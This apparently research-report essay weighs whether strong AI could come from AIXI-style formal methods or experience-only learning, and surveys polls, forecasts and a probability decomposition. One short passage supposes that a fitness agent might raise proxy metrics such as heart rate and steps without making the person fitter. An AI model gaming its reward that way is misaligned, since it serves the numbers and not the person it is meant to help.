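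The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* reports that Silver wants to build a system that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Its agents would learn internal models of the world, use them to predict the consequences of their actions, and keep adapting. In June 2026 his company agreed to use Google Cloud computers with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the company had no product then. Kahn's article three months later describes its hiring, funding and plans but reports no research results. The funding shows that investors take the idea seriously, but it isn't evidence that the idea works.

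Sutton has founded a separate company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they want to build a system with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. One obstacle is that networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones. Sutton calls this "totally curable" with ideas from a training method that he and Javed favour. He also estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, although nobody has a way to measure this.

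Sutton and Javed call synthetic data, which a computer generates, "a big mistake". They rely on the big world argument: the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent that has mastered a simulator will still be wrong about the world in many ways and must keep correcting itself. This is a good reason not to rely on simulators alone, but it is less convincing as an objection to all synthetic data. The bracket sequences don't simulate anything, yet they reduced the ordinary training data needed by billions of tokens.

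### Why the open world is harder than Go

Silver and Sutton admit that the game-playing agents never moved beyond simulations, which have closed problems and exact rewards, to open-ended problems in the real world. The two main obstacles are that the real world doesn't come with exact rules and that trials in it are slow and costly.

The lack of rules may be the smaller obstacle, because an agent doesn't always need them in advance. MuZero, another program that Silver helped to build, learned its own model of how each game worked. But it could still practise on a computer, where each game took very few resources.

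Trials take much longer outside a computer. If each took an hour, as a short chemistry experiment might, 4.9 million trials would take about 560 years. A thousand laboratories working day and night could finish them in about seven months, which is expensive but possible. For a medical treatment whose effects take a year to appear, 4.9 million trials would take 4,900 years, even with a thousand running in parallel. AlphaGo Zero also began by playing at random, and no hospital or power station could allow random actions.

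Evolution produced human intelligence without any human data, so learning from the world alone is possible in principle. But by Cotra's estimate, evolution took about 200 trillion times as many operations as Grok 4's training run, and an enormous number of animals failed to survive or reproduce in the process.

Choosing the reward is another difficulty. In Go, the reward can be for winning, which is exactly what the player wants. For an agent asked to improve someone's fitness, Silver and Sutton suggest combining signals such as heart rate, sleep and steps. The agent might improve those numbers without making the person any fitter, so they would also use the person's feedback to adjust the reward. That feedback is human data too, though there would be much less of it than in today's training. Silver and Sutton say that experience and human data aren't opposites, since a dog learns entirely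 from experience, some of which involves people.

A machine can avoid many of these harmful mistakes by learning from human records, just as people can learn which mushrooms are poisonous without eating them. Silver and Sutton themselves credit human data with giving AI the wide range of abilities that the game-playing programs lacked. They hope to keep that range while recovering AlphaZero's ability to discover things for itself.

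## How probable the approach has been judged

Researchers often forecast when strong AI will arrive, but they seldom say how likely it is to come from a definition like AIXI. The closest they have come to voting on this is a poll from 2012 and 2013, which ranked the mathematics behind AIXI thirteenth out of 17 options. The poll ranked neural networks fourth, behind three options that draw on the study of minds and brains, and this ranking looks less accurate now that neural networks are the leading approach to AI.

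### The poll

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the philosophers Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people to fill in an online questionnaire and received 170 replies. They asked which research approaches "might contribute the most" to developing machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could tick as many approaches as they liked. Such machines are not quite strong AI in this report's sense, because the definition includes manual jobs and requires only "most" professions.

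| Rank | Approach | Share of replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| 2= | Cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| 2= | Algorithms taken from neuroscience | 42.0% |
| 4 | Neural networks | 39.6% |
| 5 | Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| 6 | Large datasets | 35.5% |
| 8 | Methods nobody knew of yet | 32.5% |
| 9= | Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| 9= | Artificial evolution | 29.0% |
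| 13 | Algorithmic complexity theory | 20.7% |
| 14 | No method will ever work | 17.8% |

(The table leaves out six options, three of which did better than algorithmic complexity theory.)

Algorithmic complexity theory studies program length and includes Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff's prior. About 35 respondents chose it. The 20.7% is the share who did so, not the probability that it will lead to strong AI. The shares for all 17 options add up to more than 470%, so the average respondent ticked between four and five of them. Some of those who ticked this one may have expected it to help only a little with a machine built mostly in some other way. Others may have misread it, since computer scientists also use "algorithmic complexity" for the time an algorithm takes to run.

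Müller and Bostrom recruited four groups:

- people who had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller organised (43 of 88 replied)
- people at two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence in December 2012 (72 of 111)
- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence (26 of about 250)
- the 100 most cited living authors in AI (29 of 100)

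The Oxford group supplied 42% of the replies, which might have tilted the sample towards AIXI, since researchers regularly present work on it at that conference series. However, Müller and Bostrom found no significant differences between the groups, except that 46% of the Oxford group and none of the most cited authors chose whole brain emulation. They also found no relevant link between the approaches people chose and the dates they forecast. The median estimate was a 50% chance of such machines by 2040.

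Some sceptics refused to answer the questionnaire. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI, called it biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more answers, far too few to tell whether most sceptics had stayed away.

Neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, the main ingredients of today's language models, ranked fourth, fifth and sixth. Strong AI has not arrived, so the ranking could still prove right, but respondents who underrated the leading approach could easily have misjudged the one in thirteenth place too. A third of respondents chose unknown methods, and they have a better record, since the transformer was introduced later, in 2017.

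An older vote, held in 2006 at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, had a similar problem. It asked when we would understand the brain's mental steps well enough to simulate human thought, and 89 people voted. According to results Müller and Bostrom obtained from the organisers, 29% chose "within the next 100 years or more" and 21% chose "never". Nobody has that understanding yet, but machines now write fluent essays and prove theorems.

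### The AAAI survey of 2025

AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, published a report on the future of the field (AAAI 2025). One of its 17 chapters is about AI and cognitive science, and none is specifically about formal theories of intelligence. The society also surveyed 475 people, about two thirds of them academics. TechSpot reports that 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI.

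The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* presents the result as skepticism about language models, but the question covered current AI approaches in general. The result also doesn't show which approach the doubters would prefer. Someone who expects scaling to fail might favor a new kind of neural network, neuroscience or AIXI.

The forecast is hard to score because developers have added much more reinforcement learning and longer searches in addition to scaling. The AAAI panel said in 2025 that AI systems struggled with long-term planning and could not learn continuously. Genewein and colleagues still listed both as weaknesses in 2026.

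### What writers expected before language models

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, considered four routes to human-level AI: brain emulation, artificial evolution, machine learning and direct programming. He doubted that direct programming would succeed but ruled out none of the others. By direct programming he meant writing the whole program by hand, perhaps with a database of facts about the world. His doubt doesn't apply to direct construction (strength 1), because a program built from AIXI's formula learns about the world and so belongs under his heading of machine learning.

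His paper does not rank the other three. But according to a New Atlantis report on one of his talks, he called simulated evolution the most plausible route to machines that go on to surpass us. He argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to do the same much faster. He also wanted an "extendible" method, one that can easily be improved to produce a more intelligent machine. Emulation isn't extendible, because making an already accurate copy of a brain more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent.

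No one has evolved a strong AI from scratch, probably because it would take too much computation, which Cotra estimates at 10^41 operations. Evolutionary search has been useful in a smaller role, improving programs that language models write. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI found faster ways to multiply matrices with this method.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) also covered several routes and argued, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, that having many possible routes makes it more likely that one of them will work. That is true, but it doesn't make any particular route more likely. Bostrom thought emulation would not succeed within about fifteen years, because it needed several technologies that did not yet exist. He thought somebody could probably, in principle, write a program on an ordinary personal computer that would improve itself into a superintelligence,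 but he considered it conceivable but unlikely that anyone would soon have the necessary insight.

He gave a shorter account the same year in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, and said that nobody knew which route would reach superintelligence first. He split what this report calls the formal approach into "pure mathematics", which meant working out intelligence from first principles, and brute force. He preferred pure mathematics because it would force programmers to understand what they were building. He placed AIXI under brute force and described it as code that would produce a superintelligent agent if it had a physically impossible amount of computing power.

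A theory of how to be intelligent with limited resources would be pure mathematics in Bostrom's sense, but AIXI isn't that theory. His low opinion of AIXI as a program is therefore compatible with a much higher opinion of the formal approach.

Another of Bostrom's routes was "neuromorphic AI", which borrows principles from the brain without copying its details. He noted that the brain is a neural network that learns partly by reinforcement, and thought a few more principles might be enough. The leading systems of 2026 are neural networks trained partly by reinforcement learning. But none of his five routes includes training on enormous amounts of human text, which gave those systems most of their breadth.

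In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon listed very large datasets among the things likely to speed up AI. They said speech recognition and translation had improved most through huge amounts of human-transcribed and human-translated words. They noted that an approximation of AIXI could play Pac-Man, but that some experts doubted this was a fruitful path to human-level AI. They valued AIXI mainly because its exact definition lets people reason formally about how such an agent would behave.

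The essayist Tomasik gives the most pessimistic of these judgements in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*. He wrote that most AI researchers think AIXI and AIXItl won't work for general intelligence because they require an astronomical amount of computation. He quoted Goertzel in support but cited no survey, so "most" is his impression. He guessed that any elegant general algorithm able to work out all the details of intelligence on its own would need a huge amount of computation, as evolution did. He also doubted that scaling up deep reinforcement learning would provide planning and common sense, though he expected deep learning to remain a big component of AI.

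These writers have been right about AIXI so far, since its approximations still play small games. But it's easy to predict correctly that something very difficult won't happen within fifteen years, and the same writers did less well on the harder question of what would work. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms, and that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades. About 14 years of that period remain, and AI is already superhuman in many respects.

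### What AIXI's proponents say now

Hutter, Legg and Wyeth all co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al., 2026). The paper gives no probability that strong AI will come from AIXI, and because it has 14 authors, we can't infer from it what each of them believes. It describes brute-force approximations of AIXI as more interesting in theory than in practice, but calls more sophisticated ones, such as MC-AIXI, an active area of research.

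The paper presents strength 2 as more promising, meaning that a system designed on other grounds succeeds because it approximates AIXI's ideal. It finds "non-trivial arguments" that present methods could lead to superintelligence without hitting a fundamental theoretical barrier, but acknowledges that serious flaws in these methods may still appear. In 2012 Hutter hoped that his theory would guide the construction of intelligent machines, whereas the 2026 paper uses it mostly to explain why machines that other people built might keep improving.

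### Breaking the probability into steps

A forecast for the formal approach has to combine at least three probabilities:

1. An efficient enough method exists.
2. Someone finds it, given that it exists.
3. It produces strong AI before a conventional system trained on human data does, given that someone finds it.

The table multiplies these for each strength of the claim, with 2100 as the deadline for finding the method. The numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and others could reasonably choose very different ones.

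| | Strength 1: direct construction | Strength 2: same ideal by another road | Strength 3: no human data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A method exists | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Someone finds it | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| It comes first | 5% | No race | 10% |
| Result | 0.5% | 20% | 3.6% |

For direct construction, the 50% reflects the fact that brains show intelligence can run on limited computing power but don't show that anyone can achieve it by approximating AIXI. The 20% is low because more than two decades of attempts have produced programs for small games and simple simulations.

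The 5% applies to a race against a rival that is far ahead and moving fast. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware gives about 1.5 times more computation per dollar, spending on it grows 2.5 times, and better algorithms triple what developers can do with a given amount of computation. The product, rounded down, is a tenfold gain each year. With ten times more computation, AIXItl could search programs about three bits longer.

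Strength 2 involves no race because the system that succeeds may itself be a language model. Its second step is also different, and means that some successful system turns out to work by approximating universal prediction. The 90% for strength 3 relies on evolution as a precedent and applies only to the looser reading, in which the machine later learns languages and facts from people. On the strict reading, which allows no human language at all, the result is close to zero.

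To see which step matters most for direct construction, change one at a time over a range that informed people might defend:

| Step changed | Range | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A method exists | 20% to 90% | 0.2% to 0.9% |
| Someone finds it | 5% to 50% | 0.1% to 1.3% |
| It comes first | 1% to 50% | 0.1% to 5% |

The race changes the result most, by a factor of 50. Its upper figure is for someone who agrees with the 76% in the AAAI survey and thinks that present methods will stall for a long time. If the question is only whether direct construction will work by 2100, the race is left out of the calculation and the answer rises from 0.5% to 10%. Two people who agree about everything in the table can therefore give answers that differ by a factor of 20, if one is estimating whether direct construction will work at all by then and the other whether it will work first.

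For strength 2, most of the disagreement is about the second step. Raising that step's probability from 10% to 80% raises the result from 5% to 40%. Running the test that Zenil and colleagues used on the leading models could narrow this range.

Multiplying steps like this can mislead. Each probability has to be conditional on the earlier steps, which people easily forget. If a good approximation of AIXI is easy to find, someone will probably find it early, and then it has a better chance of reaching strong AI first. The 5% should therefore describe only the cases in which someone does find it, which are mostly cases where it is easy to find. People can also make any outcome look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. Splitting "someone finds it" into having the idea, getting the money and making it work, at 50% each, gives 12.5% without any new evidence.

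### Could today's AI find the approximation?

The decomposition so far assumes that people do the searching, but a system trained on human data might do it instead. Chalmers argued similarly in 2010 that even if emulated brains could not easily be made more intelligent, they might greatly help us find a method of building systems that could be.

AI trained on human data has already found new algorithms, including the ones for 3-SAT described earlier. It does best where a computer can check the answer, and a computer can check part of the formal approach. A program can generate sequences from known rules, run a candidate predictor on them and measure its log-loss exactly. Testing whether the resulting agent works in the open world is much slower.

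AI could improve the search for a fast program that matches the full generality of AIXI's predictor, but if one-way functions exist, there is no such program to find. Genewein and colleagues also report that most past gains in the efficiency of AI algorithms came from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. An AI doing research might therefore get further by making small improvements to language models than by looking for the breakthrough that Legg thought AIXI needed.

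Suppose AI help triples the chance of finding the approximation, from 20% to 60%. The probability that direct construction works by 2100 then rises from 10% to 30%. The probability that it also comes first rises only to 1.5%, even assuming that its chance of coming first if it works stays at 5%. That chance could easily fall, because the same AI would also speed up the development of its own successors. And if the AI that finds the approximation is already strong AI, another approach will have produced strong AI first.

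A discovery of this kind would also be hard to classify. The new machine might contain no human data and be designed entirely from AIXI's formula, in which case the machine itself would satisfy strengths 1 and 3. But it would exist only because an earlier machine had learned from an enormous amount of human writing.
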